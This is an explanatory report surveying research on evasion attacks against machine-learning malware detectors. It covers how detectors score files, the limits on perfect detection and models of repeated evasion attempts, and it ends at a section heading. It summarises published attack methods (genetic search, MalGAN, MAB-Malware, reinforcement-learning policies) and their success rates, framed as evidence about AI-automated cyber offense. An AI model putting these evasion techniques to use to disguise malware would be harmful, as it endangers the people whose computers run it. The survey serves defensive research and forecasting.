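# Evasion attacks on malware classifiers and what they predict about AI-automated cyber offense

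## How learned malware detectors work and what it means to evade one

Malware is software written to harm the people whose computers it runs on, for instance by stealing their data or locking their files until they pay. Many malware detectors now rely on machine learning. Their makers train a model on a large collection of files labeled harmless or malicious, and the model then scores new files. In an evasion attack, the attacker modifies a malicious program until the model labels it harmless, without changing what the program does.

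Since about 2013, researchers have built programs that make such changes automatically, and others have tried to build detectors that withstand them. This work can help forecast what will happen as AI agents write exploits, the code that attackers use to break into systems. AI agents are language models that work through a task in many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. They already write exploits, and malware evasion offers more than a decade of evidence on how automated attackers fare against defenders who train against them.

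### From signatures to scores

Antivirus products at first relied on signatures, exact fingerprints of known malicious files. Analysts added each malicious file's fingerprint to a database, and the product checked every file on a computer against the database. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points out that this method can detect only malware that somebody has already collected. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) notes that analysts need time to extract each signature and that attackers can escape one by encrypting or repackaging the same program. The antivirus company Kaspersky counted 33.4 million unique malicious files in 2020.

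A learned detector replaces the lookup with an estimate. Feature extraction, written φ, turns a file z into a list of numbers x = φ(z), and a scoring function h turns that list into a single number between 0 and 1. The detector's score is f(z) = h(φ(z)), and the product flags the file when f(z) reaches a chosen threshold τ. Training adjusts h so that its scores on the labeled examples match the labels as closely as possible.

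Drebin, a simple Android detector from 2014, describes each app with yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests permission to send text messages, whether its code contains a call that reads the phone's identifier, or whether a certain network address appears in it. Each "yes" becomes a 1 and each "no" a 0. A linear model gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features the app has. MalConv, a detector for Windows programs, uses a neural network that takes in the raw bytes of the file, up to about two megabytes, and learns its own features during training instead of using a hand-picked list.

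Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected 3.2 million files for *EMBER2024*, a public benchmark for malware detectors. The files first appeared between September 2023 and December 2024, and each is described by up to 2,568 numbers, such as file size, byte statistics and details of the file's header. The researchers labeled the files using VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with about 70 antivirus products. A file counted as malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and as harmless if none did on a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared. They discarded the rest. They then trained a standard model on the first 52 weeks of files and tested it on the following 12. It caught 94.48% of the malware while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless files.

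That figure describes the clear cases, since the doubtful files had dropped out. Joyce and colleagues also gathered 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal had detected at first. The same model's score for ranking malicious files above harmless ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.997 on the ordinary test to 0.57 on a harder test that used these files. Part of the drop comes from the mix, because harmless files far outnumber malicious ones in the harder test. But the model scored 0.90 on 2,709 files from malware families absent from its training data, where the mix was even more lopsided. So most of the difficulty comes from files that antivirus products had initially missed, and less of it from new families. Accuracy also declines as malware changes, a process researchers call concept drift.

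### Judging a file and judging what it does

Drebin, MalConv and the EMBER2024 model all perform static detection, meaning they classify a file by its contents without running it. Behavioral detection classifies a program by what it does when it runs, such as which instructions it executes or which system settings it changes.

Modern products combine static and behavioral checks. Static checks usually come first, because they are fast and can stop a file before it runs. They include signature lookups, hand-written heuristics (rules of thumb) and learned models, all of which Joyce and colleagues list among the technologies used by products on VirusTotal. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (Aryal, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) names Windows Defender, Avast and Cylance among the products that use machine learning. Behavioral checks take over once a program starts. Companies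 do much of this checking with endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches activity on computers, raises alerts and can block or undo actions.

An experiment that evades one static model has therefore evaded only one layer, and most academic work studies that layer. The layers also fail in different ways. Rearranging a file's contents while preserving its function leaves its behavior largely unchanged, so the behavioral layer may still detect it. The attacker can also try to vary the behavior, but only as far as the program's purpose allows, because ransomware, for example, eventually has to lock files.

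### Why the threshold cannot simply be lowered

Lowering the threshold would catch more of the malware that slips under it, but it would also flag more harmless files, which are far more numerous. Suppose a security company checks a million files a day and 100 of them are malicious. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector wrongly flags one harmless file in a hundred, which produces about 10,000 false alarms a day. At 0.1%, it produces about 1,000. Even if the detector caught all 100 malicious files, only about one alarm in a hundred would be real at the first rate, and one in eleven at the second. The rate would have to fall to 0.01% for half the alarms to be real. If an analyst needed five minutes for each alarm, 10,000 alarms would take more than 800 hours of work every day.

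People tend to misjudge this because they look at the low error rate and forget how rare the target is. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a study of attackers who misuse tools already installed on a computer, illustrates the mistake with a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test with a 1% false positive rate, the same proportions as above. The study's own detector produced far more false alarms than expected, and the researchers only later realized that the rarity of real attacks explained the excess.

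The example's million files a day is a realistic volume for a large provider. *Deep Neural Network Based Malware Detection Using Two Dimensional Binary Program Features* (Saxe and Berlin, 2015) reports about five previously unseen programs per computer per day among a security company's customers, so a million files a day corresponds to about 200,000 computers. At a 0.1% false alarm rate, a firm with 1,000 computers would get about five false alarms a day. Even that few can be a problem if the detector blocks software that people need. Some of the top false alarms in the paper's trial were installers for antivirus software.

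There is no agreed limit on the false positive rate. Raff and Nicholas (2020), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification*, found that most work that takes the issue seriously reaches rates between 1% and 0.1%, while Joyce and colleagues put the requirement for many tasks below 0.1%. The tolerable rate depends on what happens after an alarm. When analysts can review alerts, the living-off-the-land study argues for accepting more false alarms to avoid missing an intrusion. A product that blocks files automatically on millions of home computers cannot rely on analysts to check every alarm. It can send doubtful files to a slower algorithm or a human reviewer, as *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021) proposes, but it can do so for only a small share of files.

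Moving the threshold also doesn't always fix the most damaging errors. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020) describes a working detector for Microsoft Office documents that kept flagging the same 58 harmless files through several versions of the model. Raising the threshold enough to clear those files would have made the detector accept almost every file as harmless.

This helps the attacker, because a malicious program evades the detector whenever its score falls below the threshold, even if it does not closely resemble an ordinary program. The defender has set that threshold high to avoid false alarms and cannot easily lower it.

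### What the attacker knows

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes evasion as an attack on a model already in use, distinct from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the data the model learns from. Evasion attacks differ greatly in how much the attacker knows, and a success rate means little without that information. Attackers get feedback through queries, each of which submits one file to a detector to see its verdict.

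| Level of knowledge | What the attacker has | What a query adds |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The whole model, including its features and parameters | Nothing new, since the attacker can compute every score privately |
| Black-box | Only the model's outputs, here including the score | How far the latest change raised or lowered the score |
| Label-only | Only the yes-or-no verdict | Whether the file has crossed the threshold yet |

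An attacker learns much more from a detector that returns a score than from one that returns only a label. Suppose a detector flags everything above 0.9 and a malicious file scores 0.99. If the attacker can see scores and makes a change that lowers the file's score to 0.96, they learn that the change helped. With label-only access, the file is still labeled "malicious", and the attacker cannot tell whether the change helped. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, but that figure covers machine-learning classifiers in general, where the attacker often does not have to keep a program working.

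Researchers study white-box attacks, even though vendors do not publish their models, to find the worst case and because a defense that works only while its design stays secret can fail all at once when the secret gets out. Black-box and label-only results are closer to what an outsider faces. In gray-box attacks, which fall in between, the attacker has partial knowledge, perhaps the list of features but not the model's parameters. Li and colleagues conclude from their survey that knowing the defender's features is critical for attackers who develop their changes on a substitute model and hope they will also work on the real one.

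### Why a working file is harder than a feature vector

Much of the research on fooling classifiers began with images, which are easy to attack because a picture is already a grid of numbers. An attacker who finds a slight change to those numbers that makes a model label a panda as a gibbon only has to save the changed numbers as a picture.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) separates the feature space (the numbers that a detector computes) from the problem space (the real files that an attacker must produce). A detector can compute the numbers from a file, but no general procedure turns a chosen list of numbers back into a program. Different files can yield the same numbers, and some combinations of numbers match no file. With Drebin, for example, an attacker working in the feature space can simply change the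 entry "requests permission to send text messages" from 1 to 0. In the actual app, as Li and colleagues point out, removing a permission that the program uses causes an error when it runs.

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints that a real attack has to meet:

- **Available transformations.** The attacker can make only certain kinds of change to a file. Often adding material is safe and removing it is not.
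- **Preserved semantics.** The altered program must still do what the original did. No general method can prove that two programs behave identically, so researchers check this with tests, and a lenient test inflates the success rate.
- **Plausibility.** The result should pass for a genuine program if a person inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change must survive ordinary cleaning steps that involve no machine learning, such as a tool that strips out unused code.

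Meeting these constraints introduces feature changes the attacker did not choose, which the framework calls side-effect features. Suppose the attacker wants to shift the feature list x by an amount δ that would bring the score below the threshold. The code added to produce δ usually needs valid inputs and supporting components before the program will run, and these shift the features by a further amount η. The detector therefore scores x + δ + η. The attacker generally cannot work out η beforehand, and it may raise or lower the score, so the attacker has to build the file and test it. This is why automated attacks on malware detectors take the form of repeated search.

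Two theorems describe when that search can succeed. An evasive file can exist only if some permitted change to the feature list would also evade the detector. Success is certain if the attacker can also alter files in ways that change any feature by any amount without breaking the constraints. Image edits come close to meeting that condition, but changes to software seldom do. Defenders can use the first theorem to show that no working file can evade the detector, by proving that no permitted change to the features brings the score below the threshold. This holds only if the list of permitted changes includes everything a real attacker could do.

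Malware classifiers are not necessarily easier to defend than image classifiers. An attacker has to keep changes to an image small so that it looks unchanged, but can make large additions to a program that may go unnoticed as long as it works and looks plausible. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked a version of Drebin hardened so that attackers must alter more features, and found that the extra alterations made little difference to the size and structure of the finished apps. A defense may therefore look strong when researchers count changed features but add little to the attacker's work.

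### Hiding a program and breaking into a system

The evasion described so far hides a malicious program the attacker already has. Breaking in is a different task, and it calls for an exploit, which is code or input that uses a software flaw to make a system do what it should not. MITRE, a US nonprofit, separates the two in ATT&CK, its widely used catalog of attacker behavior. "Initial Access" covers getting into a network, and "Stealth" covers concealment. Until April 2026, the catalog grouped concealment with sabotage of security tools under "Defense Evasion"; MITRE's *Updates* (2026) record the split into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment".

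A single intrusion may involve both tasks. An attacker might use a flaw in a company's remote-access server to get in, then install ransomware disguised to pass the antivirus scan. Either can also occur alone. An employee who opens a disguised program from an email lets the attacker in without any exploit, and an intruder who came in through a flaw may use only the administrator's own tools, leaving no malicious file to scan. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that software flaws were the way in for 31% of breaches, ahead of stolen credentials for the first time. The figure covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so it is weak evidence about the most recent AI agents.

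Evading a malware detector and writing an exploit are similar in that a machine can propose a change, test it and try again, and the result has to work on a real system. But the evader starts with a working program and must avoid breaking it, whereas the exploit writer starts with a flaw and must build something that works. The defenses also differ. Installing a patch removes a particular flaw with no trade-off against false alarms, though a flaw stays open if it has no fix yet (a zero-day) or if many organizations have not installed the fix (an n-day). Retraining a detector only moves the boundary between files classified as harmless and malicious, and the need to limit false alarms restricts where that boundary can go. Results on evasion are therefore direct evidence about the effort needed to hide malware, and evidence by analogy about the effort needed to write exploits.

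The offense-defense balance is how much attackers must spend to succeed compared with how much defenders must spend to stop them. A new tool shifts the balance toward attackers when it cuts their costs by a larger factor than defenders' costs, even if both sides use it.

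## What theory says about perfect detection and repeated attempts

No detector can classify every program correctly. Fred Cohen, one of the first researchers to study computer viruses, proved this in the 1980s using little more than the fact that a detector is itself a program.

### Cohen's proof

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that puts copies of itself, possibly altered, into other programs. Cohen had already set out the argument in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984). It runs as follows:

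1. Suppose someone has written a perfect detector, D. Given any program, D always finishes and always answers correctly whether the program is a virus.
2. D is itself a program, so a programmer can build a copy of it into another program, P.
3. The programmer writes P so that it first runs D on P's own code. If D answers "virus", P stops and does nothing. If D answers "not a virus", P copies itself into other programs.
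4. Suppose D answers "virus". Then P never infects anything, so it isn't a virus, and D is wrong.
5. Suppose D answers "not a virus". Then P spreads, so it is a virus, and D is wrong again.

Either answer is wrong, so a perfect D cannot exist. The argument doesn't depend on how D works, so it applies to a learned detector as much as to a list of signatures. Repairing D to handle P doesn't help, because a programmer can build the repaired detector into a new program in the same way.

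Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017), reaches the same result from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes running. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer this question for all programs. Evans takes an arbitrary program, modifies it so that it cannot infect anything itself, and adds an infecting step at its end. The result is a virus exactly when the original program finishes, so a perfect virus detector would also solve the halting problem. A better definition of malware would not help, because Rice's theorem, which Evans cites, rules out a perfect test for any behavior that some programs have and others lack. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list other malware analysis tasks that researchers have shown to be impossible in general, such as recognizing behavior that starts only after a particular trigger.

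Cohen thought that watching a program's behavior would not avoid the problem. A compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, counts as a virus under the definition above when it compiles a new version of itself, though nobody would want to block it. Evans is more hopeful about monitors that intervene while a program runs, and sees no theoretical reason they couldn't be perfect. A monitor can stop a forbidden action when the program attempts it, without predicting anything. But somebody still has to specify which actions to forbid, and the compiler example shows why that is hard.

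### A virus that no algorithm detects without false alarms

Cohen's theorem shows that every detector gets some program wrong, but it leaves open whether a perfect detector might still exist for each virus. Cohen wrote in 1987 that every infection could be detected by someone. *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (Chess and White, 2000) showed that this is true only if the detector may raise false alarms.

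They described a virus that contains a small inner routine and replaces it with random code whenever it makes a copy. Each copy runs its routine on itself, stops if the routine returns "yes", and otherwise spreads. The random code could in principle be any program, including any detector proposed for this virus. The copy containing that detector behaves like Cohen's P, so the detector misjudges it. An analyst could therefore have a sample of the virus, understand it completely and still be unable to write an error-free detector for it. The result also holds under a looser standard that lets the detector report this virus when the program carries a different one.

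Chess and White expected their result to have little practical effect. A detector that flagged every program with this general structure would catch the virus, and the programs it wrongly flagged would be odd, self-referring ones that no customer is likely to own.

### How hard it is to recognize a mutating virus

Scanners mostly look for viruses that somebody has already analyzed, in programs of limited length. This is an easier task than the one Cohen considered, but Spinellis (2003) showed that doing it perfectly can still take an impractical amount of computing time.

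The proof uses satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any combination of values for a logical formula's N yes-or-no variables makes the formula true. There are 2^N combinations. Spinellis constructed a virus that carries such a formula and a counter. Each generation tests one combination, records whether any combination so far has made the formula true, and passes the record on. A program whose counter has reached the end and whose record reads "true" can be a descendant of the original virus only if some combination satisfies the formula. A detector that was both fast and always right would therefore solve satisfiability quickly.

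Nobody knows how to do that. Satisfiability is one of tens of thousands of equivalent problems, and either all of them have a fast solution or none does (Computational Complexity, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, 2026). This is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe no fast solution exists, and that a proof that one does would not necessarily provide a shortcut fast enough to use.

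The hard cases are also unlikely to occur in real infections. With 100 variables, the virus would need about 10^30 generations to work through the combinations. Spinellis also pointed out that a scanner could flag every program containing the virus's copying routine, whatever the counter and record contain. That check takes time proportional to the program's length, and users would probably tolerate the few false alarms. Spinellis was less sure about the future, because increasingly variable viruses might eventually force scanners either to miss them or to flag many legitimate files.

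### What the theorems leave open

All three results concern the worst case, a program that theorists built to defeat a detector. A detector can fail on such programs and still be right about nearly every program found on a real computer. The proofs also assume a machine with unlimited memory. Real memory is finite, which makes perfect answers possible in principle, but Evans notes that this doesn't help in practice because even 16 kilobytes can take on more states than there are atoms in the known universe.

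*Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) lists the theorems of Rice and Cohen among the basic limits on security, but adds that such limits "have never stopped us from making progress". Cohen took a similar view in the 1980s and proposed accepting some false positives and false negatives. The defender would watch for events that are rare in normal use and report them above some threshold. An attacker who knew the threshold could stay below it, but an adaptive threshold would be harder to find, and staying below it would slow the virus down. Cohen's scheme aims to make attacks slower and more expensive, so its value depends on how many attempts an attacker needs and how much time and money each one takes.

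### A model of repeated attempts

The numbers in this model are invented. An attacker has a program that the detector flags, and software that produces altered copies of the program. Each copy has a 5% chance of getting past the detector, independent of the other copies.

The detector blocks any one copy with probability 0.95. It blocks two in a row with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and 20 in a row with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36. So the chance that at least one of 20 copies passes is about 64%, and with 59 copies it reaches 95%. In general, if each copy passes with probability p, the chance that at least one of n copies passes is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

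An attacker facing a much better detector is still likely to succeed by making more attempts. If only 0.5% of copies pass, the attacker has a 63% chance of getting at least one through in 200 tries, and software can make 200 copies almost as easily as 20.

Now suppose that each blocked try also carries a 10% chance of exposing the attacker, who then has to stop. A try can end in three ways:

- The copy passes (5%).
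- The detector blocks the copy and the attempt exposes the attacker (95% × 10% = 9.5%).
- The detector blocks the copy and nobody notices (85.5%). The attacker tries again, in the same position as before.

The third outcome only postpones the result, so the chance of passing before exposure depends on the other two. It is 5 / (5 + 9.5), or about 34%. If q is the chance that a blocked try exposes the attacker, this chance is p / (p + (1 − p)q). The attacker's chance has already reached 33% after 20 tries, so further tries add almost nothing.

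| Chance that a blocked try exposes the attacker | Eventual success if 5% of copies pass | Eventual success if 0.5% of copies pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 84% | 33% |
| 10% | 34% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% | 1% |

A better detector helps the defender much more when failed attempts can expose the attacker. When failures carried no risk, cutting the pass rate tenfold only made the attacker try ten times as often. With a 10% risk of exposure per failure, the same cut lowers the chance of ever succeeding from 34% to 5%. Automation that only makes attempts faster cannot raise that 34%. To raise it, an AI agent would have to improve the copies or make failures less conspicuous. For example, doubling the pass rate to 10% would raise the attacker's chance to 53%.

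Exposure seldom stops an attacker for good, since someone who loses an account or a server can often get another. In the model, an attacker who always starts again suffers 1.9 exposures on average before a copy passes. The risk then becomes a price. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, write the attacker's cost as

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

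where Q_total counts all queries, Q_flagged counts those that the detector flags, c₀ is the base price of a query and c_flagged is the extra price of a flagged one. At a 5% pass rate the attacker needs 20 tries on average, and the detector flags 19 of them. If a try costs one cent and flags cost nothing, the whole search costs 20 cents. If each flag also costs $10 in lost accounts and equipment, the search costs $190.20.

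Debenedetti and colleagues found that existing attacks on image classifiers ignored this difference and had half or more of their queries flagged. They designed versions that drew fewer flags, but some of these needed hundreds of times as many unflagged queries, which is worthwhile only when a flagged query costs the attacker about 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that unflagged queries also have a cost. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that the few hundred flagged queries that remain are still more than enough to alert a defender, who can respond with rate limits, block lists or human review.

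### Where the model's assumptions fail

Attempts are not independent, because copies of one program share most of their contents. A detector that blocks one copy because of a feature the changes don't affect will block the rest. Suppose half of all malicious programs have a 10% chance of getting each copy past the detector and the other half have none. The average chance per copy is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of 20 copies gets through drops from 64% to 44%, and more copies can never raise it above 50%.

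Attackers can also learn from each verdict, which makes later attempts better than earlier ones. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) studies an attacker who sees only the detector's labels and wants an accepted version as close as possible to the original. It covers detectors whose flagged region or accepted region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. If distance from the original is the sum of the changes to the individual features, the number of queries needed grows only moderately with the number of features. For a convex flagged region with 2,568 features, as many as EMBER2024 uses, the paper's formula gives at most about 36,000 queries to find an evasion whose distance is within 10% of the minimum, provided that the attacker initially knows that minimum to within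 a factor of 1,000.

The number of queries an attacker needs to find an evasion close to the smallest possible change depends heavily on how that change is measured. If it is measured as the straight-line distance between the two versions, the lower bound for the same 2,568 features is more than 10^160 queries in the worst case to come within a factor of two of the minimum. Real malware detectors seldom have convex regions, so these figures illustrate how the difficulty grows and do not estimate it for any product. They also do not apply to an attacker who will accept a much larger change than necessary.

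Attackers also have a limited number of tries, because each one takes time and a vendor or network owner can block a source of suspicious files. Nelson and colleagues let their attacker test any point in feature space, but they acknowledged that a real attacker has to submit actual files and may not know all the features.

Detectors also change over time. Suppose the defender learns from every blocked copy, so that each new copy is 10% less likely to pass than the last. If the first copy has a 5% chance of passing, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding levels off at about 40%, even with unlimited free tries. Nelson and colleagues left open whether their search would work against a detector that adapts during the attack. Change can also favor the attacker, because concept drift makes a detector less accurate if its owner doesn't update it.

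### What this kind of theory can predict

In the model, attackers who can test against an unchanging detector without limit or penalty will eventually evade it, as long as their method has a nonzero chance of producing a version that passes. Learning from the detector's verdicts only makes them succeed sooner.

How soon a copy gets past the detector depends on each copy's chance of passing, which none of the theorems gives. At one try per second, the attacker waits 20 seconds on average if one copy in 20 passes, and about 231 days if one in 20 million does. How much the attacker loses in the process depends mostly on what happens after a failed try, which defenders partly control. The theory is even less informative about harm, because it only models getting a copy past one detector. To do harm, the program must then run without being stopped by behavioral checks or by analysts who notice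 what it does.

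## Laboratory attacks on research classifiers, 2013 to 2026

Since 2013, researchers have estimated the chance that an altered copy of malware evades detection by attacking detectors they built or could run on their own machines. Their success rates range from 10% to 100%. Some of this variation comes from better attacks, and much of it comes from experimental choices, such as which files to attack and whether to run the altered files afterwards.

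### The search loop

Nearly all of these attacks use the same loop. A program changes the malicious file, runs the detector on the result, and keeps the change if it helped evade detection. Careful versions also check after each change that the file still works.

In the earlier example, the detector flags every file that scores above 0.90, and the malicious file scores 0.99. The search first tries change A, which lowers the score to 0.96. The program still runs, so the search keeps A. Adding change B raises the score to 0.98, so the search drops B. Change C lowers the score to 0.85 but makes the program crash, so the search drops C too. Change D lowers the score to 0.89 and the program still runs, so the search stops after four queries. Without the check that the program still runs, the search would have stopped at C and counted a broken file as a success.

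The attacks differ mainly in how they choose the next change. In a gradient attack, someone who has the whole model calculates which change lowers its score most. A genetic search makes many randomly altered copies of a file, keeps the most promising, and alters those again. In reinforcement learning, a program practices on many files, receives a numerical reward when a file evades the detector, and learns which changes to try in which situation.

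### Calculating the best change

According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), the earliest attacks on detectors of malicious PDF documents relied on hand-made rules, and the first to treat evasion as an optimization problem came from Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, online 2017). Their detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a PDF's internal structure. The attacker solves

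minimize g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max and x ≥ x⁰

where x⁰ is the original file's list of counts, x the altered list, g the detector's score, and d the number of keywords added. The condition x ≥ x⁰ says that counts may only go up, because removing objects from a PDF tends to corrupt it while adding them is easy.

The best attack on a linear model is easy to find because each keyword has a fixed weight. The attacker adds more of the keyword that lowers the score fastest until it reaches its cap, then moves to the next. The experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, with the threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.5%. Five to ten added keywords evaded the linear model almost every time. An attacker who knew only the features and the type of model did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files labeled with the real detector's verdicts.

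Neural networks seemed much harder to evade at first. Their scores barely change far from the boundary between harmless and malicious files, so the attacker could not calculate which changes would help. Biggio and colleagues then added a term to the formula that moves the altered file toward regions where harmless files cluster, and the attack began to work on neural networks too. The networks had seemed robust because the original attack was weak, a problem that can also mislead people testing defenses.

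Biggio and colleagues altered lists of PDF keyword counts and argued that these are easy to turn back into files, but they never ran an altered PDF. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, made a similar argument for Android apps. They trained neural networks on more than 120,000 apps, over 5,000 of them malicious, using yes-or-no features like Drebin's. The best network reached 97% accuracy with 2% false positives. With full access to the network, the attack repeatedly added whichever absent feature would most raise the "harmless" score, up to a fixed limit. It could add only features that appear in an app's list of declarations, on the reasoning that extra declarations don't interfere with the code. Up to 85% of the malicious apps then passed as harmless.

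### Searching with files that run

An outsider rarely has access to the whole model, but *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014) pointed out that most successful attacks up to then had assumed such access. The paper studied PDFrate, a real online service that estimates the probability that a submitted PDF is malicious.

*Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) describes a genetic search whose only information about the detector was the scores it returned. The search randomly deleted, inserted or replaced parts of a malicious PDF, taking new material from harmless documents. It then sent each altered file to the detector and to a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that opens the file and records what happens. It discarded any file that no longer contacted the same internet addresses as the original.

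The genetic search was tested against a reimplementation of PDFrate, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and against Hidost, which classifies files by the paths that connect the objects inside a PDF. Hidost's designers had built it to resist evasion, and reported that the strongest attack they could think of raised missed files from 28 to 30 in 5,000. The search evaded both detectors with all 500 of its files. On one desktop computer, this took less than six days for PDFrate (16 minutes per file) and about two days for Hidost (five minutes per file). Most of that time went to the sandbox, which could test about 1,000 files an hour. At that speed, the search could have tried at most about 270 versions per file against PDFrate and about 80 against Hidost.

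The two detectors, PDFrate and Hidost, had learned traits that malicious files in their training data happened to share. For example, most of those files contained no ordinary text because their makers didn't need any. An attacker can change such a trait without touching the part that does the harm. For 388 of the 500 malicious files, versions that evaded Hidost also evaded PDFrate, although the search for them never used PDFrate. Versions that evaded PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only two files.

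Xu and colleagues suggested that hiding the scores might make their search infeasible, though they doubted that it would protect a detector with weak features for long. A year later, *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) described a way to search without scores and tested it on the same two detectors and the same 500 files. The method counts how many changes it takes to flip the detector's verdict and how many it takes before the file stops working. These counts replace the score with a measure of distance, but obtaining them takes more submissions.

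### Altering features without altering files

Hu and Tan (2017), in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, introduced MalGAN, which trains two neural networks together. A substitute detector learns to imitate the target classifier from its verdicts, and a generator learns to alter malware so that the substitute classifies it as benign. The attacker knows which features the target uses and sees its verdicts, but knows nothing else about it.

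In 2017, Hu and Tan tested their MalGAN attack on 180,000 programs, about 30% of them malicious, and six kinds of detector. Before the attack, each detector caught more than 90% of the malware. Afterwards, the detection rate was between 0% and 0.2% when the attacker and the detector were trained on the same programs, and at most about 2% when they were trained on different ones.

But MalGAN never produces a program. It represents each file as a list of 160 yes-or-no entries, one for each system function that a program might call, and its generator changes some entries from "no" to "yes". In a real program, each change would need working code, with the side effects that Pierazzi and colleagues described, and nobody checked whether the detector would still be fooled with those side effects included. The attacker also had unusually much information. *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques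 for Malware Detection* (2023) notes that the original MalGAN gave the attacker and the detector the same list of functions, and that a later version changed this.

The label-only attack also needs a large number of queries. The attacker's training set held about 32,000 malicious programs, and in the example that Hu and Tan plot, detection reached zero after about 40 passes through it. Each pass needs new verdicts on the altered lists, so the generator would have used more than a million verdicts by then, which someone who owns the detector can get for free.

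### Learning from one file to the next on Windows

Windows programs are harder to alter than PDFs because a small mistake can stop them from running. Anderson and colleagues (2018) introduced reinforcement learning to this problem, rewarding an agent for choosing changes that evaded a Windows malware classifier. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) reports that on 200 files held back from training, the attack succeeded 10% to 24% of the time, depending on the source of the files. Random changes did only about two percentage points worse, so the learning contributed little.

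Later attacks did better. Demetrio and colleagues (2021) used a genetic search that adds content to a file, then ranks and recombines the additions. Song and colleagues' MAB-Malware uses a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that tries different kinds of changes and gradually favors those that have worked. Some of these changes replace instructions in the program's code with equivalent ones. Once a file evades the detector, MAB-Malware removes changes one at a time and keeps only the necessary ones, which also lowers the risk of breaking the program. Song and colleagues reported success rates of 74% to 97% against open detectors. Researchers who built a competing attack tested all three against EMBER, the 2018 predecessor of EMBER2024, and reported success rates of 77% for MAB-Malware, 74% for the genetic search and 99% for their own attack.

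EMBER has become a standard target, but a high evasion rate against it may not predict success against other detectors. Košťál and Jureček describe a reinforcement-learning attack that succeeded against EMBER 54% of the time and against MalConv only 11%. Success also varies with the kind of malware. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) applied MAB-Malware to three malware families separately and found evasion rates of up to 90% against ordinary detectors and detectors retrained once on evasive files.

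### A policy that transfers between detectors

The attacks described so far either learn little that applies to a new target or need a great many verdicts to learn something that does. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) tried to solve both problems for Android in *REPLICANT*. Their attacker never sees the target's score, features or training data. It trains a stand-in detector on its own collection of apps, and a reinforcement-learning program practices against that detector. At each step, the program either adds a fragment of code from a harmless app or submits the file for a verdict. It receives a small penalty for each addition and each detected submission, and a large reward for evading detection. The program learns a policy, a rule for choosing the next step given the current state of the file, which the attacker can then apply to new malware and to a detector not used in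 training.

The experiment, the largest of its kind, used 42 detectors, one for each combination of seven detector types, three feature sets and two training years. Each detector could serve as the stand-in or the target, which gave 1,764 pairings. With at most 20 queries per file, the policy evaded the target for 78.8% of files on average. The experiment also tested the older method of making a file that evades the stand-in and submitting that same file to the target.

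| How the stand-in differs from the target | Success with the policy | Average queries per file | Success when reusing a finished file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the files it learned from | 96.6% | 3.6 | 59.4% |
| In the kind of model | 87.4% | 5.8 | 44.7% |
| In the features | 78.8% | 7.6 | 42.5% |
| In model, features and training year | 73.0% | 8.5 | 41.3% |
| Average over all 1,764 pairings | 78.8% | 7.4 | 43.3% |

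A finished file evades a second detector only if the two detectors happen to draw their boundaries in similar places. The policy can keep adding to a file and resubmitting it until the file crosses the second detector's real boundary. The policy did worst against a detector that had itself been trained by reinforcement learning, but it still succeeded 41% of the time when everything else differed too.

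McFadden and colleagues also tested a control that chose additions and submission times at random, and it evaded the detectors for 59.4% of files. About 19 points of the policy's 78.8% therefore reflect what it learned, and the rest reflects how easily added code shifts these detectors. Three earlier Android attacks evaded detection for 56.6% to 65.2% of files under the same rules, so two of them did about as well as the random control. The comparison somewhat disadvantages these attacks, which were designed to use the target's scores but here had to use the stand-in's.

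If attempts were independent, as in the earlier model, a 78.8% chance of success within 20 tries would imply a 7.5% chance per try and an average of 10.5 tries per file. The policy averaged 7.4, so many files must get through quickly while a minority almost never do. One would expect this when copies of the same program share most of their contents.

### How many altered files still work

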